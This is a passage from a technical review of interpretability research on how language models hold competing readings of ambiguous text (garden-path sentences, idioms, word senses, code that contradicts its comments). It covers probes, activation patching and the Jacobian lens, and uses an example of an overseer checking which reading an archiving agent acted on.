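where a is the feature's activation and m is the preference. To improve the estimate, they averaged the slope ∂m/∂a over ten steps between zero and a. A feature with an activation of 0.4 and an average slope of 0.5 would contribute about 0.2 to the preference. The features with large enough effects, together with the links between them, form a feature circuit. Pythia's circuit had 65 features for the "signed" sentences and 155 for the "knew" sentences.

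Most of these features detected single words. A detector for "the" affected the preference even though "the" fits both readings equally well. In the upper layers, some features corresponded to grammar. One was active on words where a subordinate clause could end, another on objects and nouns after prepositions, and a third on subjects like "the song" in "knew the song was too long".

### Reversing the preferred reading

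The researchers then edited these grammatical features to see whether the preference would reverse. In the "signed" sentences, they set Pythia's subject detectors to 2.0 at "bill" and its object detectors to zero. They also moved the signal for the end of a clause from "bill" to "signed". After these edits, Pythia preferred "was" to the comma. Similar edits in the other direction led it to the misleading reading of the "knew" sentences. Editing the same number of random features had almost no effect. The researchers repeated the experiment on about 7,950 sentences of each type and got the same results.

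The edits also reversed Gemma's preference in the "signed" sentences. In the "knew" sentences, they raised the probability of a full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and lowered that of "was" to one in a billion. This made the full stop more likely than "was", but both were unlikely, so the edited model probably predicted something else.

These results show that the features can control which reading a model continues. They are weaker evidence about how much each feature contributed to the original continuation, because an activation of 2.0 is about five to seven times the average natural level and the interventions changed several groups of features at once.

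### Evidence that both readings were active

Hanna and Mueller next measured how active the features for each reading were when Pythia read the ambiguous sentences. Average activations ranged from 0.27 to 0.41 across both readings and both sentence types, and on average more than half of the features for each reading were active. Averages that high require at least some sentences to activate features for both readings, so they can't come only from pooling sentences that each had a single reading.

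The researchers also trained probes to predict the grammatical relation between the verb and the final noun. For "signed" and "bill", the probes gave most of the probability to "bill" being the object, but a moderate amount to the two words being unrelated. For "knew" and "song", they gave more probability to the words being unrelated than to "song" being the object. The probes gave both readings some probability in every layer except the last, where they worked poorly.

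However, the probes also gave some probability to both readings of the unambiguous sentences, where one reading should have been impossible. This may reflect the probes' own uncertainty. The probes are also not entirely independent evidence, because many of the features important for their predictions also appeared in the circuits. In two layers with grammatical features, these shared features made up 35% to 45% of the circuit features.

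The choice of sparse autoencoder may also affect how a model appears to handle two parses, even when the activations are the same. *Priors in Time* (2025) compared representations of neighbouring phrases in 50 garden path sentences and in ordinary ones. The similarity between phrases depended strongly on the type of sentence when measured with standard sparse autoencoder features, but hardly at all when measured with a component designed to capture what can be predicted from earlier text.

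Hanna and Mueller's circuits also reproduce the models' behaviour badly. The usual measure is faithfulness, the average of

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the difference between the two tokens' log-odds, and "nothing" means the model with all its features removed. A perfect circuit scores 1. Pythia's scored 0.20 for the "knew" sentences and 3.48 for the "signed" sentences, and Gemma's scored 0.07 and 0.23. A score of 3.48 means the circuit exaggerates the preference, probably because it leaves out many opposing features. Getting close to 1 took hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to interpret by hand. The circuits therefore contain real influences on the output but don't give the full balance between the readings.

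The preference measure is also limited because it depends on single tokens. "Was" is only one of many words that could begin the rest of the sentence, so a fall in its probability doesn't necessarily mean that the model is no longer using that reading.

Hanna and Mueller also distinguish representing an ambiguity from recognising it. A model that activates subject and object features at the same word represents both readings, but it may have no mechanism for detecting that they conflict.

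### Follow-up questions that use different features

The researchers also gave the models complete sentences and asked yes-or-no questions about them. "The boy fed the chicken smiled" means that the boy who was given chicken smiled, so the correct answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. People often answer yes to such questions. Pythia gave the same answer to nearly every question, so the researchers studied only Gemma. Gemma answered correctly 83.3% of the time for the "knew" sentences and 70.9% of the time for the "signed" sentences.

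They then found the features that affected Gemma's answers and compared them with those that had affected its continuations. Of all the features in the two sets, 0% were shared for the "knew" sentences and 0.2% for the "signed" sentences. The strongest features behind the answers were unrelated to either parse. Many favoured "yes" or "no", including some that were active on phrases like "Certainly" and "Of course".

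Removing features gave a similar result. On the 48 questions about the "signed" sentences, removing the ten strongest features for the misleading reading gave Gemma one more correct answer, and removing the ten strongest for the other reading made no difference. Features from the "brought" sentences had a larger effect. Removing those that favoured the misleading reading gave four more correct answers, and removing the opposing ones gave five fewer. These changes are in the expected direction if the features represent the reading, so the answers may partly depend on it.

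Gemma's answers were therefore poor evidence of how it had read the beginning of the sentence. Likewise, if a model has archived sales-table-2026 and an overseer asks whether "old" applied to the tables, the model may work out a new answer, or favour "yes", without using whatever led it to archive the table.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The questions were about what the finished sentence meant, and a model could answer correctly after abandoning its earlier reading. Both sets of features were also incomplete, so some shared features could be missing.

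Stronger models have also had trouble with these questions. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) found that GPT-5 was right 46.8% of the time on garden path sentences, compared with 93.7% on other difficult structures.

### Rewriting activations towards one parse

Two studies of BERT show how an intervention can miss information that a model uses. BERT is an older language model that reads a whole sentence at once and fills in hidden words.

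In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used sentences like "The woman saw the boy and the dog were falling", with "were" hidden. "Were" fits if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, while "was" fits if "the dog" begins a new clause. As in the archive request, the ambiguity is about how far a group of words extends.

The researchers trained a probe to predict how far apart words are in the parse. They then changed the model's activations until the probe predicted the parse they wanted. If z′ is the edited activation, s′ the desired parse and L the probe's error, each step is essentially

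z′ ← z′ − η∇L(p(z′), s′)

where p(z′) is the probe's prediction and η sets the size of the step. The probe stays fixed, and the rest of the model continues from z′. The result is a counterfactual embedding, an estimate of what the activations would have been if the sentence had had the other structure.

These edits changed BERT's choice of verb in the expected direction, especially in the middle layers, but had little consistent effect on a version of BERT trained to answer questions. One test sentence was "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", followed by "Who was desperate?" The answer should include the women on only one of the two parses. The model's answer depended more on which layer the researchers edited than on which parse they chose. The researchers suggested that this model might not use syntax at all, though they said the result didn't prove it.

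### Several copies of the same information

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) offered another explanation. Suppose a model's activations contain two copies of the parse, and the model uses one while the probe uses the other. Edits based on the probe will then change only the probe's copy, and the answer will stay the same even though the model depends on the parse. This differs from overdetermination because the model may depend on only one copy, which the researcher has not edited.

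To check for such copies, they split each 768-number activation vector in half. They then estimated how much information each half contained about a word's depth in the parse, meaning how many steps it is from the top:

| Version of BERT | First half | Second half | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Trained to answer questions | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

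The figures are in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. Either half of the vector contained nearly all the information that could be found in the whole. If the halves had contained different information, the figures for the whole vector would have been much higher.

The solution was to train the probes with dropout, which hides a random part of the activations at each training step. A probe can't rely on one copy of the information that is often hidden, so it learns to use all the copies. Edits based on these probes did change the question-answering model's answers in the expected direction. In all three sets of test sentences, any amount of dropout gave larger effects than none.

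Dropout doesn't account for the whole difference from the 2021 result, because the researchers also trained their probes for longer, which increased the effect of some probes without dropout. Still, the probes with dropout had more influence on the answers even though they predicted parses less accurately. The most accurate probe may therefore not be the best one for finding what information a model uses.

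Even with better probes, the edits didn't always have an effect. For the models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, no edit moved the probabilities by more than 1 percentage point. One of these models scored 99% on a test meant to require syntax, with questions such as whether "The doctor near the actor danced" implies "The actor danced".

The researchers also used the method to improve answers. The question-answering model had to say, for example, what was green in "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green". Editing its activations towards the correct parse raised its score on 288 such questions, which suggests that it had not already been making full use of that parse. As with steering, the improvement doesn't show what caused any particular unedited answer.

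The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) hid the verb "is" in sentences like "The skater the officers love is happy". They edited BERT's activations to represent the hidden verb as inside the clause "the officers love", which should make "are" more likely. Every layer contained information about where the clause ended, but only edits in the middle layers affected the verb as English grammar predicts.

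### Parses of unfinished sentences

BERT can use words that come after an ambiguous phrase, but most current language models can't. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested GPT-2, which reads from left to right. Its probes predicted the steps a parser would take after each word, such as linking two words or moving on to the next one. The sentence "Even though the band left the party went on" has two possible parses until "went on" appears. In one, the band left the party, and in the other, "the party" begins a new clause.

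Editing the activations towards the second parse made continuations like "went on" more likely. The largest effect was in the second layer of the smaller GPT-2 model. The paper describes it as an eightfold increase, or 3 nats, though 3 nats is about twentyfold.

Only one of the three probe designs had the expected effect, and Eisape and colleagues call the effects small in absolute terms. They also tried continuations that fitted both parses or neither. The edits should have had little effect on these, but the results were harder to interpret, so the edits may have changed more than the parse. Hanna and Mueller used the same design for their own parse probes but doubt that a language model encodes the parsing procedure the design assumes.

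### Readings that persist after a correction

More recent work covers much larger models. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) tested 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. In most experiments, a model read a garden path sentence, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", then the beginning of an unrelated one, such as "While the nurse washed the baby". Ding measured whether the first sentence made the model more likely to treat "the baby" as the object of "washed". People show a small effect of this kind. Participants in an earlier study supplied an object 33.6% of the time after a garden path sentence, compared with 29.1% after a version with a comma.

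A model could also respond to the missing comma or to the verb. To separate these influences, Ding used four versions of the first sentence:

| | Verb can take an object | Verb can't take an object |
|---|---|---|
| No comma | While the man hunted the deer ran | While the man slept the deer ran |
| Comma | While the man hunted, the deer ran | While the man slept, the deer ran |

Ding subtracted the right-hand result from the left-hand one in each row, then subtracted the second row's difference from the first row's. This gives the effect of having a missing comma and a suitable verb together, the combination that would lead a reader to think at first that the man hunted the deer.

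This effect was positive in all 22 models in the main experiment, so the abandoned reading was still influencing the text that followed. It averaged 0.72 nats, which about doubles the odds that the model treats "the baby" as an object. That is 76% as large as the effect of a sentence in which the man did hunt the deer.

A transformer can't revise its activations at earlier positions, so those at "the deer" can't reflect the later word "ran". Ding replaced them with the activations from the version with a comma, where "the deer" is already a subject. In the two largest of the nine models patched, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, only about 1% of the effect remained, although the intervals extend to just over 20%. Across all nine, 37% remained. Replacing the activations at "ran into the woods" instead left the effect intact. The abandoned reading therefore reached later text mainly through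 the activations at "the deer".

In a further check that supports this, Ding replaced the activations at "the deer" with ones from another context that had the same mistaken reading, and between 70% and 111% of the effect remained. Moving the activations along a single probe direction worked less well and beat random directions in only three of seven models. This fits Tucker and colleagues' finding that a model can represent a parse in more than one place.

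The largest models may also respond to the string of words itself. "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" contains the words "hunted the deer", but the deer can't be the object of "hunted". This sentence produced only 12% of the original effect in the typical model, but 45% in Llama-3.1-70B. Ding defined the main comparison after examining the first two models, and some later predictions failed, although the effect appeared again in new sets of sentences.

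These experiments show that a model can keep a mistaken reading at one position and a corrected one at another. They don't directly replicate Hanna and Mueller's finding that both readings are active at the same word.

Ding found further evidence that follow-up questions are a poor guide to the earlier reading. Models often answered yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?" But in the ten models that could answer the control questions, sentences that produced more yes answers didn't have a larger effect on later text. Correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.30 to 0.15, even though each measure was fairly consistent by itself.

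Explicit corrections don't remove the earlier information either. Ding gave nine models statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", then had them complete "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the control, the first statement put a dinner on Thursday instead, so the model saw the same day in both cases. In eight of the nine models, the corrected statement raised the odds of "Thursday" relative to "Monday" by a factor of about 2 to 10 compared with the control. A model could still answer "Monday" despite this shift. The remaining model, which had been trained to follow instructions, shifted away from "Thursday".

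Ding concludes that adding a correction is a weaker intervention than removing the original text. If a user replied to the archive request with "I meant only the old tables", the activations at the original "tables" would stay the same, and a narrow reading there could still affect what the model did with sales-table-2026. Editing the original request and rerunning the model would avoid this.

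## Interventions on word senses, idioms and conflicting code

A garden path sentence eventually rules out one of its readings, but "He would kick the bucket" may stay ambiguous, because the man could either die or kick a pail. Researchers have used activation patching to study idioms like this one, words with two senses, and code whose comments contradict what it does. The results depend heavily on which prompts the researchers compared and how they scored the model's response.

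### Scoring an idiom's two meanings

Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, took 245 idioms whose literal meaning people had rated as plausible. They put each idiom in a sentence that stops just before a revealing word, and had a large model write a paraphrase of each meaning:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous | He would kick the bucket because he was so |
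| Figurative | He would die because he was so |
| Literal | He would kick the container because he was so |

"Old" or "sick" would suit the figurative meaning, and "angry" or "mad" the literal one. To find such words, the researchers compared the large model's next-word scores after the two paraphrases. The 20 words that the figurative paraphrase favoured most became the set C_f, and the 20 that the literal paraphrase favoured most became C_l. Each sentence s then gets two scores, which are total probabilities:

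F(s) = Σ p(w | s) for the words w in C_f

L(s) = Σ p(w | s) for the words w in C_l

If a model gives "old" a probability of 0.2, "sick" 0.1 and the other 18 figurative words nothing, its figurative score is 0.3.

Many of the chosen words are much weaker evidence of the model's reading than "sick" is. For "They were up the creek because they were a", the literal list includes "group" and the figurative list includes "bunch". The score for any one idiom is therefore a noisy measure of how the model understood it, and averages over all 245 are more reliable.

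### Where the figurative meaning comes from

Most of the experiments used Llama-3.2-1B. Each of its layers has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The researchers ablated one part at a time by replacing its output at the idiom's words with the average over all the idiom sentences. Ablating attention at layer 1 (the second, since numbering starts at 0) lowered the figurative score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16. Ablating the feed-forward part in the first few layers had a similar effect. From layer 4 onwards, neither ablation had much effect.

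The same ablations at layer 1 affected the paraphrases much less, so these early layers seem to be especially important for processing idioms. This makes sense because the model can't work out from "kick" and "bucket" that the phrase means dying. It has to retrieve that meaning from what it learned in training.

Oh and colleagues also conclude that the early layers suppress the literal meaning, but the rise of 0.16 is weak evidence for this. Probabilities add up to one, so when the figurative words lose 0.30, other words must gain it, and some of those will be on the literal list even if nothing was suppressing them.

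To test whether the early components are sufficient for the figurative meaning, the researchers copied outputs from the idiom sentence into the literal paraphrase for the early feed-forward parts and the 20 attention heads that had mattered most. The figurative score rose by 0.17 on average and the literal score fell by 0.29, whereas copying random components changed both by less than 0.01. But the change in the figurative score varied widely between idioms, with a standard deviation of 0.49, almost three times the average. For many idioms, the score probably stayed about the same or fell.

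### Two routes to the next word

The model predicts the next word at the last position, "so". Attention can copy information about the idiom there directly or through a word in between, such as "because". From layer 4 onwards, the activations at "because" resembled the figurative paraphrase more than the literal one. The researchers therefore suspected that the route through "because" favours the figurative meaning, while a more direct route favours the literal one.

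They separated the routes with two kinds of patch. To test the route through "because", they replaced the activation at that word with one from a paraphrase and left the idiom alone. To test the direct route, they replaced the activations at the idiom's words and then put the original activation back at "because", so that any effect had to bypass that word. The table gives the largest change in each score at any layer:

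| Route tested | Patched from the figurative paraphrase | Patched from the literal paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Through "because" | figurative +0.17, literal −0.09 | figurative −0.10, literal +0.13 |
| Direct | figurative +0.20, literal −0.25 | figurative −0.10, literal +0.10 |

The direct route seems to carry mainly the literal meaning. Replacing its contents with the figurative paraphrase lowered the literal score by 0.25, while the opposite replacement lowered the figurative score by only 0.10. The evidence that the other route favors the figurative meaning is weaker. The two meanings are about equally strong at "because" when judged by the same losses (0.10 and 0.09). The only evidence for a figurative preference there is the slightly larger gain (0.17 against 0.13) and the resemblance between activations.

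"Direct" means only that the information bypassed "because", so it could still have passed through "he" or "was". Three other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, showed the same general division between routes.

If the two meanings take separate routes, a researcher who examines one position may find one reading and miss the other. A probe at "because" might detect the figurative meaning in a run where the literal meaning reached the output by another route. But these results are averages over many idioms, so they don't establish that both routes were active in any particular run.

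### What an earlier sentence changes

The researchers then added a sentence before the idiom. "His breath rattled after every step" suggests that the man is dying, and "The vending machine ate his coins" suggests that he is about to kick something. They kept only the cases where the added sentence moved the model's scores toward the intended reading.

After a figurative context, ablating the early feed-forward parts lowered the figurative score by up to 0.62 and raised the literal score by up to 0.66. After a literal context, the figurative score still fell by up to 0.33. The literal context had weakened the figurative reading but must have left the figurative words with at least a third of the probability, on average, because a score can't fall by more than its starting value.

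Attention in layers 3 to 7 helped correct this. Ablating it after a literal context raised the figurative score and lowered the literal one, so this attention had been supporting the reading that fit the context.

A final experiment changed the context available to the idiom's words. An attention head matches a query from one position against keys from earlier positions to determine which values to copy. The researchers kept the idiom's queries but took the keys and values from the other context. This moved the model towards the other reading. After a literal context, the effect appeared mainly in layers 2 to 6, and after a figurative one, it began at layer 0.

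Something similar might happen if the archive request followed the remark "Finance still needs this year's tables". The model could come to favour the wide reading while the narrow reading still had some influence on what it did with sales-table-2026.

### Words with two senses

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied single words. Some have unrelated senses, like "bank", and others have a newer sense that grew out of an older one, like "mouse". The researchers ran pairs of sentences through GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B and compared the activations at the shared word, h_A and h_B, using cosine distance:

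d = 1 − (h_A · h_B) / (|h_A| |h_B|)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For words with unrelated senses, it rose and then fell:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (mean) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The researchers also converted each layer's activations straight into next-word predictions, as if that layer were the last. The predictions for the two sentences grew more different through the layers, even in the late layers, where the activations became more alike. In GPT-2, the KL divergence between the predictions averaged 2.1 in the early layers, 10.7 in the middle and 16.5 in the late layers.

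For example, suppose activations have only two coordinates, and the second is the log-odds of "river" over "money" as the next word. In a middle layer, the two senses of "bank" are at (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their cosine distance is 0.4, and the probabilities of "river" are 0.73 and 0.27. In a late layer, they are at (20, 3) and (20, −3). The probabilities are now 0.95 and 0.05, but the distance has fallen to 0.04 because both senses share a first coordinate that is much larger than the second.

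To check whether the late differences still mattered, Scott and colleagues swapped the word's activation between the two sentences, one layer at a time. They counted how many of the model's ten most likely next words matched those for the sentence the activation came from. For words with unrelated senses, the overlap averaged 0.23 to 0.34 for swaps in the early layers, 0.66 to 0.79 in the middle layers and at least 0.95 in the late layers. The overlap rose similarly for words with a newer, related sense.

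The late-layer results are less informative than the middle-layer ones. At the last layer, the model's prediction after a word depends only on that word's activation, so swapping the activation necessarily swaps the prediction. After a middle-layer swap, the remaining layers could still use the original sentence, but they often didn't undo the swap.

Some of the pairs used to measure distance are also poor tests of word sense. These models process text from left to right, so in "The bank of the river was muddy" the activation at "bank" can't reflect "river". "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are identical up to "pen", so the activations at "pen" are identical too. The pairs in the swapping experiment are better because the differing word comes before the ambiguous one, as in "The steep bank" and "The local bank".

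As a control, the researchers measured distances for words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama these were much smaller, between 0.11 and 0.22. But the sentences about banks, unlike the reordered ones, also differ in vocabulary, which might partly explain their larger distances. Comparing two differently worded sentences that use "bank" in the same sense would test this.

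An earlier study, *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023), did control for wording. It used sentences like "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", where "he" refers to Paul. Changing "successful" to "available" makes "he" refer to George. Swapping activations between the two versions shifted which man ALBERT, an older model, preferred as the referent of "he". Swapping activations between versions ending in "accessible" and "available", which both point to George, had no significant effect. The swaps therefore seem to have transferred meaning and not just the identity of a word.

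Despite its flaws, the word-sense study gives good reason not to judge a reading by similarity alone. In Llama, setting one layer's activations to zero typically reduced the distance between the two senses by only about 4% to 14%, but it removed at least 95% of the difference between the predictions. The resemblance that Oh and colleagues found at "because" may likewise not show which reading the model is using. An overseer who compared the archive request with its two explicit versions might find the activations equally close to both, even though the model was about to act on the narrow reading.

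### Code that contradicts its comments

Programmers often leave a comment or a function name unchanged after they change the code. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, tested what models do when the two disagree. They wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions. In the original, the description matched the code, for example by saying "even" where the code checked for a remainder of 0. Another version changed the description, such as "even" to "odd", and the last changed the code, such as 0 to 1. The researchers then asked four models what each function would output. The table shows how often they were right:

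| Model | Description matches | Description changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

Accuracy fell by 39.7 percentage points on average. Many of the wrong answers were the ones the description implied, and these made up as much as 49% of a model's answers. The models did not consistently follow either the code or the description, though Llama followed the code in most cases where only the description had changed. The effect size, Cohen's g, ranged from 0.30 to 0.50, where 0.50 means that every answer whose correctness changed went from right to wrong. These figures probably overstate how often such conflicts mislead models, because the researchers kept only pairs that had misled at least one of the four models.

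They then copied activations between matching and conflicting versions, one position and layer at a time. They scored each patch by how far it moved the model's preference between the two possible answers:

recovery = (m_patched − m_destination) / (m_source − m_destination)

Here m is the difference between the two answers' log-odds scores, the source is the run that supplies the activation, and the destination is the run that receives it. A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it moved the preference all the way to that of the source run. The effect appeared in different places at different depths:

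| Position | Layer with the largest effect | Median recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Changed words | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Intermediate tokens | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| Last token before the answer | 23–26 | 1.00 |

In one function, patching "odd" in an early layer affected Qwen's answer. In later layers, the effect moved to the 0 in the code and then to the last token. By the middle of the network, the activation at the 0 apparently reflected both the description and the code.

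The recoveries near 1 were almost guaranteed, because the changed words are nearly all that distinguishes the two prompts in the earliest layers, and the final token determines the answer in the last layers. The results for intermediate tokens are more informative, but Abdelsalam and colleagues counted only positions with a recovery of at least 0.3 and used the best layer for each, which raises the median. Half of the runs had at most one intermediate token that met this threshold.

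The models also had to write three tests for each function, such as checking that it returns the right value for 4. When the description and code conflicted, the share of tests that passed fell by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points. Between 18% and 42% of the tests encoded what the description said. Up to 15% passed but used an input for which both versions give the same result, so they couldn't reveal the conflict. An overseer who relied on those tests would have the same problem as one who checked the archive request using only sales-table-2021.

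A failing test isn't necessarily a mistake by the model. The code determines what a function outputs, but the description may better reflect what the programmer wanted. If the code has a bug, a model that follows the description will write a test that exposes it.

### What the contrast prompt traces

All three studies copied activations between two prompts, so they could locate only what differed between those prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds where it represents the language. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) changes either the correct option's symbol or its content in multiple-choice questions. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* changes either the word in which a model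 counts letters or the letter it counts.

The archive request shows how easily a contrast can trace the wrong thing. Suppose that a model correctly answers "no" when asked to "archive the old reports and old tables" and shown sales-table-2026. Three changes would turn the correct answer into "yes":

| Change | What patching would trace |
|---|---|
| "old tables" to "all tables" | which tables the request covers |
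| both "old"s to "new" | whether the user wants old or new files |
| the file's year from 2026 to 2021 | the age of the file |

Only the change to "all tables" matches the difference between the wide and narrow readings. A researcher who used another change might find a patch that reliably reverses the answer and wrongly conclude that the patch contained the reading.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using closely matched prompts and patching unrelated states as a control. The code study has the most closely matched prompts, since it changes only one or two small parts of each function. The idiom paraphrases differ in grammar and vocabulary as well as meaning, although the random components are a useful control. The word-sense sentences often share little besides the ambiguous word.

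In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) measured how much such choices matter. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, disrupting the subject's name with random noise made the most important layers look two to five times as influential as replacing it with a similar name did. They also tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply her name. Changing the two names at the beginning of the sentence revealed all three attention heads that copy the answer under almost every method, whereas changing the second mention of John missed most of them.

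Copying in only one direction can also miss a component. If either of two components is enough to make a model archive a file, replacing one doesn't change the answer, but copying one into a run where the model leaves the file alone does. If the action needs both components, replacing one changes the answer, but copying only one into the other run doesn't. Abdelsalam and colleagues patched in both directions and found similar patterns.

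### How the score changes the result

Zhang and Nanda also scored the same patches in different ways. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the last token of the subject's name had 4.33 times the effect of its middle tokens when measured by the probability of the correct answer, but only 1.22 times when measured by log-odds. The results differ because probability doesn't rise evenly with an answer's score. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the same increase of 2 in the score can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

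Probability also can't fall below zero, which limits how large a drop patching can show. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 before patching. A component that opposed this answer could lower its probability by at most 0.03 on average, so one such attention head went undetected. The idiom scores have the same limitation. If the figurative score was already low for some idioms, removing the figurative meaning from a route couldn't lower the score much, even if that route had carried the meaning strongly.

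Log-odds avoid this floor but can also mislead. A patch that damages the model may make both answers about equally likely, which looks like a partial shift towards the other reading. Checking each answer's score separately helps detect this. Yamakoshi and colleagues note that a ratio of two probabilities also ignores their size, so it can be noisy when both are very low. In the garden path experiments, for example, editing Gemma made a full stop more likely than "was", though neither was likely.

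Recovery scores are also hard to interpret because they divide the shift by the original difference between the prompts. A recovery of 0.5 could be a shift of 0.1 when the prompts differed by 0.2, or a shift of 2 when they differed by 4. Abdelsalam and colleagues therefore excluded pairs that differed by less than 0.1. An overseer would still learn more from the raw shift about whether a patch could change a decision.

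### From the next word to a long task

All three studies found that a meaning can influence the output from different positions at different layers, and that changing it there can change what the model writes next. But they measure only preferences between words or short answers. An agent that archives hundreds of files might list the folder, write a plan, open some files and then run a command, so there may be no single step at which to compare its preference for "yes" or "no".

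Patching also requires two runs whose positions match. Once a model starts writing, the runs soon contain different text, and there may be no corresponding position to copy from. Abdelsalam and colleagues warn that their method may not transfer to large collections of code for similar reasons. For the tests, they avoided the mismatch by holding fixed everything the model had written up to the expected value and patching only that last step.

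A researcher could treat the archive task in the same way, by stopping the agent just before it decides about sales-table-2026. But the agent might already have written a plan to "archive all tables". Patching the original request would then have little effect, even if the narrow reading of that request had produced the plan. In the test-writing experiment, tokens the model had already written carried some of the information about the conflict, with a median recovery of 0.54, which suggests that this could happen.

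To measure the whole effect, the researcher would have to patch the request before the agent wrote anything, let it carry out the task many times and compare what it did with the files each time. This would take far more computation than scoring one word. It would also show whether the agent corrected itself, for instance by asking the user. None of the models in these studies had a chance to correct themselves. They also couldn't run the code they were reading, which would have exposed a wrong prediction immediately.

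## Translating activations into words, and asking the model

Probes and patches test readings that a researcher has already written down. Some newer methods translate activations into words, so an overseer can look for a reading without listing the candidates first. An overseer can also examine the model's written reasoning or ask the model which reading it used.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later. They used it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

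The method starts with the residual stream vector h at layer ℓ and position t. A small change to this vector slightly changes the final-layer vectors at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is a table of slopes, one for each pair of a number in h and a number in a final-layer vector. If raising the number in h by 0.01 raises the number in the final-layer vector by 0.03, the slope for that pair is 3.

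Slopes from a single prompt reflect what the model happened to be doing with the information in that prompt. To find what an activation generally disposes the model to say, the researchers averaged the slopes over many positions in 1,000 passages of text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then score words in the same way as the model does after its last layer:

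lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the average includes later positions, a word can rank highly even if the model isn't about to output it. When Sonnet processes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranks highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

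In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise. In the last few layers, they just predict the next token. An overseer who read the lists from those last layers while a model was deciding about sales-table-2026 would probably find "yes", which the output already shows.

### Exchanging one concept for another

The lens assigns each token a direction at each layer, so researchers can use it to edit activations as well as read them. In one experiment, they asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer", which had ranked highly in the lens just before. They then measured how much of the "soccer" and "rugby" directions the activations contained and exchanged the two amounts:

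h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the two directions, c contains the two amounts, and σ swaps the amounts. If an activation contains 3 units of "soccer" and 0.5 of "rugby", the edited one contains 0.5 of "soccer" and 3 of "rugby", and everything outside those two directions stays the same. After the swap, Sonnet answered "Rugby".

This result isn't very surprising, because the researchers built the directions from effects on the model's output. A harder test is whether these directions matter more than the rest of a concept's representation. For each concept, the researchers recorded the activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by its name, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They approximated the result with a sum of 16 lens directions. This verbalizable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They then repeated the swaps with each part separately:

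| What the researchers swapped | Target among the five most likely answers |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The verbalizable part of the concept vector | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

Even the remainder's small effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original values, so it apparently worked by causing later layers to write the concept into those directions.

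However, the comparison favours the verbalizable part. The researchers scaled all the edits to the same size. Because a part with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, they amplified it nearly four times as much as the remainder. The figures show which directions change the answer most at equal size, but not how much each contributes at its natural strength.

Swaps can also change a step that the model never states. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions of this kind, swapping the hidden step produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the hidden step took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the "spider" swap didn't work only because the "spider" direction contained part of the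 "eight" direction.

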